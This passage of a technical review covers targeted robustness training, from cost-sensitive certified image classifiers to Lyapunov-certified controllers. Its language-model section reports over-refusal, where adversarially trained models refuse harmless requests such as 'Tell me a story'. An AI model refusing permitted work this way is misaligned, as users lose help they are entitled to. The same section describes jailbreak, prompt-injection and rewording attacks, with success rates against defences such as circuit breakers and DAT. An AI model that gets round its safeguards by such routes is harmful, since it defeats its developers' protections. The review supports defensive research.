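| Robust, weighted by cost | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

The robust cost of 85.197 is the maximum that this matrix allows on the MNIST test set, so the bound rules out almost none of the costly errors for either network without robust training. Weighting errors by cost in ordinary training reduces costly mistakes on clean inputs but gives no certificates.

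The claim that cost-sensitive training maintains accuracy holds only in comparison with a network that is already robust. The table also shows that the cost-sensitive network's clean error is nearly four times that of the standard network. The cost of the clean errors is a better argument for cost-sensitive training, which raises it only from 0.054 to 0.060, while robust training against all errors raises it to 0.252.

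Zhang and Evans show the errors left out of the cost matrix only in colour-coded grids for the tasks with graded costs, and they give no overall robust error for the cost-sensitive networks. An error with zero cost does not enter the robust term, so only the standard loss and any side effects of protecting other pairs limit it. An unprotected pair of classes could therefore be much less robust than under training that covers all errors.

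The dual bound also limited Zhang and Evans to small networks, which they describe as toys. Certified training has since become more practical. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, training takes about an hour for the simplest MNIST setting and about a day for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A developer could add a cost matrix to any method that bounds the margin over each wrong class.

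### Cost-sensitive randomised smoothing

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the cost matrix to larger networks by replacing the dual bound with randomised smoothing. Smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, then averages the outputs in regression or returns the most frequent label in classification. A small perturbation of the input can change each label's frequency only by a limited amount.

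If the winning class has a vote share of p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the prediction cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes over all pixels, unlike the limit on each pixel in the earlier experiments.

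Xin and colleagues compute the cost-sensitive radius by taking p_B from the most frequent costly class instead of the runner-up. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a ransomware program gets 70% of its votes for ransomware, 25% for adware and 5% for harmless. The standard radius is 0.25 × (0.524 + 0.674) ≈ 0.30. If labeling the program harmless is the only costly error, the radius is 0.25 × (0.524 + 1.645) ≈ 0.54. A perturbation of length 0.4 might therefore change the prediction to adware, but it can't change it to harmless.

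The algorithm estimates vote shares from a sample, using a lower confidence limit for the winning class and an upper limit for each costly class. The usual method skips the upper limits and assumes all the remaining votes go to a single other class. This sometimes gives a larger radius, so the algorithm returns the larger of the two. With "cat" as the true class on CIFAR-10, the usual method gave the larger radius for 0.9% of images when one wrong class had a cost and for 22.1% when all nine did.

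A narrower target makes certificates easier to obtain even if the network stays the same. Xin and colleagues tested an ordinary smoothed network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of length 0.5. It had certificates for 22.3% of cat images when every wrong class counted as an error, 33.6% when only bird, deer and dog did, and 50.4% when only dog did. Some of the improvement in a cost-sensitive result can therefore come from the weaker requirement.

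The Margin-CS training method adds two terms to the usual loss on noisy images. One raises the certified radius of the sensitive examples, weighted by cost, up to a high threshold. The other does the same for the remaining examples up to a lower threshold, so the other classes still get some robust training, unlike under Zhang and Evans's objective. For each task, the table compares Margin-CS with whichever of four methods for overall robustness gave the highest certified share. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

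| Data | Protected class or error | Certified, best overall method | Clean accuracy | Certified, Margin-CS | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cat | 27.3% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bird and deer | 30.2% | 66.9% | 46.8% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cat read as dog | 58.0% | 65.7% | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Imagenette | Petrol pump | 64.6% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| Imagenette | Chainsaw and petrol pump | 59.2% | 80.6% | 72.0% | 82.1% |
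| ImageNet | Street sign | 70.0% | 57.1% | 84.0% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet | Two kinds of large lizard | 45.0% | 58.4% | 61.0% | 54.2% |

On both ten-class datasets, the gain is smaller for two sensitive classes than for one. Clean accuracy is about the same or higher on those datasets but falls by around four points on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness improves without compromising accuracy.

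A much simpler method gives most of the benefit in the first task. When Xin and colleagues combined adversarial training of the smoothed classifier with a slightly higher weight on cat images, 53.5% of the cat images had certificates, compared with 54.8% for Margin-CS. Margin-CS has a clearer advantage for single errors. When only mistaking a cat for a dog counted as an error, 92.4% of cat images had certificates, compared with 80.4% for the simpler method.

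Margin-CS improves on Zhang and Evans's method mainly in accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 test with a single costly error and perturbations of length 0.25, its clean accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for the older method. The certified shares were 93.5% and 92.4%, respectively.

Xin and colleagues also classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and counted missing a malignant lesion as ten times worse than calling a benign one malignant. Margin-CS certified 34.4% of the sensitive images, compared with 21.1% for the best overall method, and detected 41.3% of the malignant lesions instead of 25.0%. It still missed more than half of them on unaltered photographs. These ordinary errors would matter more to a patient than the classifier's resistance to an attack.

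Accuracy fell sharply in one class, which the overall figures do not show. With "cat" as the sensitive class, the clean error on cats fell from 40.1% under the overall method to 11.1%, but the share of dogs that the network mistook for cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Its other mistakes on dogs became rarer, but in total it misclassified 53.5% of dogs, up from 31.0%. The cost matrix penalizes labeling a cat as anything else but not labeling a dog as a cat, so a network can reduce its loss by labeling uncertain images "cat". Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable under the chosen costs, although they suggest more balanced training as future work. In a malware detector, the same shift would produce many false alarms.

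### Feature-convex networks

Pfrommer and colleagues define asymmetric certification for problems with two classes, only one of which is sensitive. If the model assigns an input to the sensitive class, the certificate guarantees that no small perturbation can move it out. Earlier malware detectors had a related property, but it depended on the assumption that an attacker could only add features to a program. Pfrommer and colleagues allow any change up to a given size and build the one-sided guarantee into the structure of the network.

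Their classifier computes a number g(φ(x)) and predicts the sensitive class if g(φ(x)) + τ is above zero. The threshold setting τ is the developer's choice. The feature map φ is a simple transformation of the input, and g is a convex function, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. A tangent plane at one input therefore gives a lower limit on g everywhere. As long as this lower limit keeps the sum above zero, the prediction must stay in the sensitive class, which gives a radius in closed form:

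$$r(x)=\frac{g(\varphi(x))+\tau}{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\lVert\nabla g(\varphi(x))\rVert_{*}}$$

The numerator is the model's confidence. In the denominator, Lip(φ) is the most the feature map can stretch a perturbation, and the other factor measures how steep g is.

With a single input x, g(x) = x² − 1, no feature map and τ = 0, the model predicts the sensitive class whenever x lies outside the range from −1 to 1. At x = 2, g is 3 and its slope is 4, so the certified radius is 3/4 = 0.75. The true distance to the boundary is 1, so the certificate is sound but conservative. At x = 0.5, g is −0.75 and the model predicts the other class. Certifying that prediction would require an upper bound on g, to show that it stays below zero, but the tangent gives only a lower bound, so the method can certify only predictions of the sensitive class.

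Raising τ to 0.5 increases the radius at x = 2 to 3.5/4 = 0.875, but the model now predicts the other class only when x is between about −0.71 and 0.71. A developer can get larger certificates by accepting more false alarms. In the limit, the model assigns every input to the sensitive class, so the radii are infinite but it gets every input from the other class wrong.

Pfrommer and colleagues make g convex by using ReLU layers and keeping the weights after the first layer non-negative, except on direct connections to the input. Without a feature map, the inputs that the network assigns to the other class must then form a single convex region. Such a network can separate a sensitive ring from a cluster at its centre, but it can't do so when the cluster is the sensitive class, because any convex region that contains the ring also contains the cluster. The feature map reduces this problem by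 appending the absolute values of the input. Training uses the standard loss and a penalty on steepness, with no search for a worst case.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on two similar MNIST digits, two kinds of shirt from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, and malware from the Malimg dataset. They set τ so that clean accuracy was equal for both classes. When they measured perturbations by the sum of all changes, their radii were similar to or larger than those of every competing method on all four datasets. Under this measure, g can change by at most the size of the perturbation times its steepness in the most sensitive pixel, and that steepness tends to be small in a large image. When they used Euclidean length, as Xin and colleagues did, their radii were generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. A specialised architecture did much better than their method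 on the digits and shirts when the limit applied to each pixel separately.

Computing a certificate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On Malimg this took 0.003 seconds per input, compared with 112 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. The certificate was also certain, whereas smoothing gives one that holds only with high probability.

Each pixel in Malimg represents one byte of a program, so a radius of r covers any change to up to r bytes. The radii were about a hundred times larger than those from smoothing. But licensing problems with ordinary software meant that the test separated one family of malware from a mixture of 24 others, so it does not measure how well the method distinguishes malware from harmless programs. Pfrommer and colleagues also expect little immediate practical effect, because reordering a few unrelated instructions can change many bytes without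 changing what the program does.

The convex structure also limits accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex network without a feature map could fit the CIFAR-10 cat and dog training images perfectly, but the one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on those images and 57.3% on test images, where guessing would give 50%.

### True classes and predicted classes

The methods differ in whether the protection depends on what an input is or on what the model calls it.

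| Method | Target | Class that determines the target | Effect on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Evans | Any chosen errors | True class | No robust loss on zero-cost errors; their size is not reported |
| Xin and colleagues | Any chosen errors | True class | Some robust training; error on dogs rises from 31.0% to 53.5% |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | One class of two | Predicted class | No certificate; accuracy falls as τ rises |

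A target based on the true class suits a test set, where the labels are known. Evaluators can use it to measure how often an attacker could disguise a malicious program, counting programs that the detector misses without any attack as failures. In operation, the true class is unknown, but a certificate based on the predicted class can accompany each result. This certificate applies only if the model has already classified the input as sensitive.

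This limits what an operator learns from a feature-convex malware detector. When the detector flags a program, the certificate shows that small changes would not have prevented the alarm. When it classifies a program as harmless, an attacker may have altered the program to avoid detection. Ruling this out requires a certificate for the harmless prediction, which the convex structure does not provide. A developer could check harmless predictions with dual bounds or smoothing, which can certify either class.

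### Setting the costs

All of these methods require someone to decide which errors matter. This may be easy with two classes, but a full cost matrix for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet covers 999,000 possible errors. Certification time for Xin and colleagues' method can also grow with the square of the number of classes. They argue that most applications have only a few critical errors, so most of the matrix would be empty.

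Costs can also vary within a class. A cost matrix assigns the same costs to all ransomware, whether it attacks a home computer or a hospital. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives each training example its own cost. Its methods include multiplying an example's loss by its cost, drawing high-cost examples more often, and training only on the costliest 30%, 50% or 70% of each class. These methods address ordinary errors. Zhang and Evans's results suggest that cost weighting without a robust loss would provide no certificates, but a developer could multiply each example's term in their robust loss by its cost.

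*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes adversarial training that gives more weight to classes that are harder to learn, to reduce unintended gaps between classes. Such weights would protect cats and dogs more because they look alike, even if confusing them did no harm, and could neglect an easily recognised class in which a rare error would be disastrous.

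## Language models trained to be robust only on harmful requests

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a prompt called a jailbreak can get past this training. Some defences against jailbreaks combine two losses, as the targeted loss for the fuel sensor does: a loss on general text to preserve ordinary behaviour, and a worst-case loss on harmful requests only.

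### A utility loss and a refusal loss

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each harmful request x in the training data comes with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The model turns every token of the request into a list of numbers called an embedding, and CAT perturbs these numbers instead of the words. Over ten steps similar to PGD, it searches within a fixed distance of each embedding for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training then minimises

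$$-\alpha_u\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\in D}\big[\alpha_t\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\alpha_a\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]$$

where f_θ(y | x) is the probability of answer y to request x. The first term is a standard loss on D_u, a set of about 200,000 general conversations called UltraChat. The second is a robust loss on D, the harmful requests, which come from a benchmark called HarmBench. Xhonneux and colleagues set the utility weight α_u to 1 and the other two weights to 0.5. If the robust loss is the average of its two parts, the balance weight λ is therefore 0.5. Training uses seven general examples for every harmful one.

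Suppose that under the perturbation, the model gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful answer 50%. The robust term is −0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.46. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 1%, the term falls to −2.25. Raising the probability of the refusal further could lower the term by only another 0.05, but the term falls without limit as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero. In early experiments the harmful-answer part tended to dominate, and models trained too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore weaken both parts of the robust loss beyond set thresholds.

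The fuel sensor should estimate the quantity accurately both inside and outside its target range, but a language model should refuse requests inside the range and help with those outside it. The robust loss and the utility loss therefore reward opposite behaviour. A model that refused every request would have a very low robust loss, and only the utility loss would penalise it.

### Perturbing and rerouting internal activations

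Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model, to the activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, only at the token positions of the request and with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They expected these layers to represent ideas more abstractly than the embeddings do, and thought training there would therefore reach the source of the unwanted behaviour.

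For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, they also replaced the utility loss with a retention loss, which penalises changes from the original model on general text. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{ret}}}\Big[\sum_{v} p_0(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x)}{p_\theta(v\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here p₀ and p_θ are the original and the retrained model's probabilities for each token v. If the original model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the retrained model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. It is zero if the probabilities are the same. In these experiments, the retention loss generally preserved performance better than training on the recorded conversations, but it also preserves the original model's faults, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests.

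Circuit breakers use the same division of the data without searching for a worst case. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train on text that contains harmful answers and push the activations away from those of the original model. At step t of T, the loss is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_0(x_s),\,r_\theta(x_s))\big)\;+\;\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\lVert r_0(x_r)-r_\theta(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

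where r₀ and r_θ are the original and the retrained activations, x_s is a harmful example and x_r a general one. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the ReLU stops the push. The second term is a retention loss on activations instead of probabilities. Its share of the total, which corresponds to λ, rises from 0 at the start of training to 0.5 at the end.

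Newer methods change which harmful examples the robust loss covers and how much weight each one gets. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduces distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses a second language model to write 1,000 versions of each harmful request and keeps the 16 that most reliably expose the model's weaknesses. DAT then applies CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a KL retention loss on UltraChat.

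*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, a method that leaves the prompts unchanged and replaces the average robust loss over a batch with τ log E[exp(L/τ)], where L is the loss on one example. This gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets about 55% of the weight at τ = 10 and 88% at τ = 1. WARDEN thus concentrates robustness further within the target range, on the hardest harmful requests.

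### Attack success and general ability

The table gives values before and after training. General ability is the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, except for circuit breakers, where it is the average of six benchmarks. The studies used different attacks, graders and harmless requests, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and model | Attack measure | Attack success | General ability | Harmless requests answered | Source |
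|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, Mistral-7B | One attack (GCG) | 87.5% → 17.5% | 54.3 → 50.7 | 100% → 100% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| CAT, Phi-3-mini | One attack (GCG) | 25% → 5% | 69.4 → 67.3 | 97.5% → 65% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Latent, Llama-3-8B | Mean of six tests | 19.6% → 1.8% | 63.8 → 61.3 | 100% → 99.8% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | Mean of ten tests | 38.1% → 3.8% | 68.8 → 68.3 | 97.8% → 93.8% | Zou and colleagues |
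| CAT with WARDEN, Llama-3-8B | Mean of four tests | 5% → 0% | 64.9 → 63.6 | 100% → 65% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DAT, Llama-3-8B | Any of five attacks | 100% → 36% | 63.8 → 63.9 | 66.0% → 46.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| DAT, Qwen2.5-14B | Any of five attacks | 100% → 18% | 78.9 → 77.3 | 74.8% → 46.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Attack success falls in every row, and general ability changes by less than four points. That change is much smaller than the 35 points of clean error that IBP training added on ImageNet, although exam scores and classifier error rates measure different things.

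Two of the studies tested how much of the improvement comes from the worst-case search. On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training without perturbations lowered the mean attack success rate from 19.6% to 6.0%. Adding perturbations to the embeddings and activations lowered it to 1.8%, but the MMLU score was 2.6 points lower than with refusal training alone. Xhonneux and colleagues removed the perturbations from a variant of their method and found almost no gain in robustness. The search seems to matter in both studies, although refusal training alone accounted for most of the reduction in attack success that Sheshadri and colleagues found.

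Perturbing embeddings is popular mainly because it takes little compute. R2D2, an earlier method that searches over text, needs 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. But training against embeddings doesn't always produce robustness to text. *SecPO* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which a document or web page that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. Six versions of embedding-space training failed to improve on ordinary training with fixed text examples. In one of them, increasing the search from five steps to ten lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also lowered the score on a harder version of MMLU from 45.2% to 25.9%.

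### Over-refusal

The main drawback of targeting harmful requests is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble them. Hu and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 66% of them. After CAT, latent adversarial training, DAT or MixAT (which combines embedding and text attacks), it complied with between 44% and 46%. MMLU scores rose slightly under DAT and fell by less than three points under the other three methods, so a developer who looked only at exam scores would have missed most of the decline.

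According to Xhonneux and colleagues, one reason the usual benchmarks miss over-refusal is that evaluators often run them without the chat formatting that surrounds a real user's request. A model may refuse far more often with that formatting. When the researchers put 5,700 MMLU questions to Zephyr-7B in chat format, the original model refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

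The measured rate of over-refusal also depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. After latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues generated to match the style of their harmful ones, but with only 44.4% of the XSTest prompts in Hu and colleagues' evaluation. General conversation datasets such as UltraChat probably contain few requests that sound dangerous, so the retention loss would do little to penalise over-refusal on the requests where it is most likely.

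*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to words and phrases that a model learns to associate with refusal. Some of these express harm, but others merely happen to occur in the harmful training examples. The HarmBench requests, for example, are mostly commands. In experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it complied with only 42.5% of 40 simple harmless commands. This shift toward refusal resembles the one in the cost-sensitive image classifier, which became more robust on cats partly by labelling more dogs as cats.

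### A target range without a fixed boundary

Harmfulness has no numerical scale, so developers define the range with a list of examples instead of limits such as 0.6 and 1.0 for the true fuel quantity. The protection depends on what the list contains. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted requests from its own category well. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

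Evaluation also requires judging whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave that to another model. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their grader counted as successful had failed. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a different grader made the opposite error, passing harmful answers as safe. Published attack success rates could therefore be too high or too low.

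Rewording is harder to cover than sensor noise. A 1% change to every reading covers the noise that the engineers observed, but two sentences can express the same request and have very different embeddings. Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of failure. The search may miss the worst perturbation around a training example, or the training set may contain no example close to what users write. CAT reduces only the first kind of failure. After CAT, four attacks on Llama-3-8B each succeeded on at most 13% of requests, but an attack based on natural rewordings succeeded on 88%. The rewording attack also succeeded on 92% of requests to a model with circuit breakers.

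None of these methods provides a certified bound. An attack success rate, like the loss that PGD finds for an image, shows only what the evaluators' attacks could do. The perturbation set may not be well defined either. In DAT, for example, Hu and colleagues do not limit the size of the embedding perturbation and control its strength only through the number of search steps.

Hu and colleagues prove that the average robust loss on their generated prompts differs from the loss on real harmful prompts by at most 2Mε. M is the largest possible robust loss, and ε measures how far the generated prompts differ from the real ones. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, the difference would be at most 0.2. The result explains why more realistic prompts should help, but nobody has measured ε. M could also be very large, since they removed the thresholds that limited the loss in CAT.

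Small test sets add uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tested each attack on 40 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on none of 40 randomly chosen requests, the same attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

### How defenders respond

Zou and colleagues argue that a defence should cover harmful outputs instead of inputs, so that developers don't need to anticipate every wording. Attackers can ask for a harmful answer in countless ways, but the answer itself has to pass through the model's activations. Their own tests support this, since attacks they had not trained on had low success rates. But the later rewording attack succeeded 92% of the time, which shows that their training had not reliably disabled harmful outputs.

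Others try to cover more of the possible inputs. *MixAT* (2025) attributes its better generalisation to broader coverage of possible attacks, but in Hu and colleagues' evaluation, at least one attack still succeeded on 77% of requests to its version of Llama-3-8B. DAT reduced this to 36%. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts for each harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the rewording attack fell from 54% to 22%. XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%, so the extra harmful data did not add to over-refusal.

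The comparison favours DAT, however, because the rewording attack uses the same generation technique as DAT's training prompts, applied to a different set of harmful behaviours. DAT and CAT performed about equally well against the other four attacks, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to rewordings from another source.

WARDEN concentrates training on the hardest examples, which can make a model refuse harmless requests. With one version on Llama-3-8B, no attack in the test succeeded, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. With τ set another way, it answered all of them, and the mean attack success rate was 4.5%. On Zephyr-7B, adding WARDEN to a variant of CAT that uses no general conversations reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 97.5% to 47.5%, though Zhang and colleagues present over-refusal as an occasional exception. They acknowledge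 that giving more weight to known examples cannot guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

To reduce over-refusal, developers can add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the general data. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines 5,000 harmful prompts with 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 prompts from XSTest. Zou and colleagues also put XSTest in their retention data, and their model complied with 67% of requests in Hu and colleagues' evaluation, slightly more than the original model. Hu and colleagues point out that this probably reflects training on the test rather than a general ability to recognise harmless requests.

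*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The model answers each prompt four times, and the developers train it on an answer that isn't a refusal. If all four are refusals, they discard the prompt. This keeps 91% of the prompts for the larger of their two models but removes those the model refuses most consistently, which are the clearest cases of over-refusal.

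A more radical response leaves harmful requests out of the training data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies latent adversarial training to 66 statements about personality traits. Earlier latent training used 150,000 harmless and 4,500 harmful examples. The paper argues that a model trained this way should generalise better because it cannot overfit to a list of harms. This approach would train a general disposition instead of targeting a chosen range, so it would no longer assume that developers can identify in advance where robustness is needed.

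Defenders can also cite evidence that safety doesn't require over-refusal. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models almost never complied with harmful requests. The models differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't show what happens to a single model as its developer puts more weight on refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models and found that none made refusal both hard to disable and easy to correct without reducing general ability.

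## The case for robustness over the whole operating domain

A developer who trains for robustness on a target range assumes that failures elsewhere will do little harm. The fuel sensor's developers accepted large errors at low quantities because those quantities mattered less to them. That reasoning holds only if failures outside the range don't affect performance inside it, which is doubtful when a model's output affects its later inputs.

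### Failures that spread through a feedback loop

A controller reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action that changes the state it reads next. Suppose the state is a single number that should settle at 0. The controller multiplies this number by 0.8 at each step, except between 0.4 and 0.6, where a fault makes it multiply by 1.5. A state that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.72, then to 0.576, where the fault raises it to 0.864. Multiplying by 0.8 can't take the state from above the faulty band to below it, so the state never gets below 0.4. The fault covers a fifth of the range from 0 to 1, but it prevents every state that starts above 0.4 from settling at 0, including those where the controller's first action is correct.

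A Lyapunov function can rule out such behaviour. It gives each state x a number V(x), often compared to energy, which is zero at the equilibrium where the system should settle and positive everywhere else. The developer chooses a box 𝓑 of states and a threshold ρ, and has to prove for every state x_t in the box that

$$V(x_t)<\rho\ \Rightarrow\ V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)\ \text{ and }\ x_{t+1}\in\mathcal{B}$$

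where x_{t+1} is the next state and κ is the minimum rate at which V must fall. If V starts below ρ, it is lower after one step and the state is still in the box, so the condition applies again at the next step. With κ = 0.1, V is at most 0.5% of its starting value after 50 steps. Every trajectory that starts in the region where V is below ρ, called the region of attraction, therefore ends at the equilibrium. The proof needs to consider only one step from each state, but it has to cover all the states. In the faulty system, with V(x) = |x|, the condition fails between 0.4 and 0.6, so the region of attraction can't extend beyond 0.4.

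Earlier methods trained a controller and a Lyapunov function on counterexamples, which are individual states where a search found the Lyapunov condition violated. This removes most violations but often leaves networks that are slow to verify, because training does not use the verifier's bounds. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on certified bounds instead. Most certified training covers a small neighbourhood of each example, but they need to bound the violation over the whole operating domain, a box so large that a single bound would be far too loose. They therefore divide the box into pieces and keep splitting those that fail.

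A controller that halves a one-dimensional state at every step shows why splitting the range helps. If V is the state itself and κ is 0.1, the developer has to prove that 0.5x − 0.9x is never positive. On the range from 0.2 to 1.0, interval arithmetic subtracts the lowest value of the second term, 0.18, from the highest value of the first, 0.5. The resulting upper bound is 0.32, which is too loose to prove the condition. After a split at 0.6, the bound for the upper piece is 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04, so that piece passes. The bound for the lower piece is still 0.12, but every part of it passes after two more splits, at 0.4 and 0.3, which leaves the smallest pieces where the bounds are hardest to tighten.

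Shi and colleagues use tighter bounds, which enclose each nonlinear operation between straight lines, and split pieces throughout training. After each pass through the data, they halve every piece that failed, along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss for the two new pieces. The loss also includes a small term for violations found by PGD and a term that keeps the region of attraction large. Without the second term, training could satisfy the condition by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, and the guarantee would then cover hardly any states.

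The table shows five of the nine settings tested. Region sizes are volumes in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row. The share of the box is the certified region's volume divided by the box's volume.

| System | State dimensions | Pieces at the end of training | Pieces that passed by then | Certified region, best earlier method | Certified region, new method | Share of the box |
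|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 239.04 | 505.4 | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, large torque | 2 | 596,100 | 98.4% | 18.27 | 20.79 | 58% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 3,795,905 | 99.95% | 0.037 | 1.35 | 8% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 29,015,573 | 95.6% | 3.29 | 54.39 | 1% |
| Drone that estimates its state from a laser sensor | 8 | 20,448,758 | 94.0% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

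A certified accuracy of 94% does not prove that the drone with the laser sensor is stable, because a trajectory could pass through one of the remaining pieces. The same accuracy would be excellent for an image classifier, where each certificate holds regardless of the others. To prove stability, a separate verifier kept splitting the failed pieces until all of them passed, which took 2.7 billion pieces for this drone and 12 for the pendulum. When the verifier started from the pieces made in training, it verified the drone in 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for the earlier method. However, training took two hours instead of seven and a half minutes.

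This method also protects a chosen region. The developer picks the box, and the guarantee covers only the states in it where V is below ρ. For the six-dimensional drone, these make up about 1% of the box, partly because the region is roughly an ellipsoid, which can fill at most about 8% of a six-dimensional box. No trajectory can leave the certified region, so weaknesses outside it can't affect a system that starts inside. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, chose the fuel sensor's target range for its importance and did not examine whether an engine operating there would stay there.

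The proof also assumes that the system's equations are exact. The experiments use only simulated systems with at most eight state dimensions, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification may fail for systems with many more.

An advocate of targeting can reply that many models aren't part of a feedback loop. When a classifier mislabels one photograph, the next photograph is unaffected. For a virtual sensor, it depends on how the estimate is used. If the engine only logs the fuel estimate, an error at a low quantity has no further effect. But if a controller uses the estimate to correct the next injection, the error could move the engine into a different operating range. Targeting is still possible then, but the developer would have to choose a range that the system cannot leave, rather than choosing by importance alone.

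### The worst input in a domain

An average over a range can also hide a dangerous input, as the mean worst-case error for the fuel sensor did. Minimax regression removes this problem by minimising the largest error over the whole domain 𝒳:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \big|f(x)-\hat f(x;\theta)\big|$$

Here f is the true function and f̂ is the model that approximates it. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, replaces the maximum over the training points with a smooth approximation, because the location of the maximum can jump as the model changes, which makes fast optimisation methods hard to use. With prediction errors e_k and a sharpness setting γ, the approximation is

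$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{k}\left(e^{\gamma e_k}+e^{-\gamma e_k}\right)$$

For errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and γ = 10, this gives 0.504, close to the true maximum of 0.5. The largest error accounts for about 97% of the gradient with respect to the errors, compared with 71% under mean squared error.

A model that fits its training points well may still have a large error between them. After each round of training, the method uses a global optimiser to find the point in the domain where the model's error is largest, then adds that point and its true value to the training set. The largest error can rise from one round to the next, so the method keeps the best model from all the rounds.

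Bemporad tested this on model predictive control, in which a computer uses a model of the system to plan several actions, applies the first one, and plans again. Because planning is slow, engineers often train a network to imitate the controller. The network in this example has four inputs and hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons.

| Training | Training points | Mean squared error | Largest error found | Time |
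|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 100,000 random | 0.00062 | 0.399 | 70 s |
| Smooth maximum | 100,000 random | 0.00053 | 0.398 | 79 s |
| Smooth maximum, worst points added | 1,000 initial and 1,000 added | 0.00029 | 0.065 | 2,233 s |

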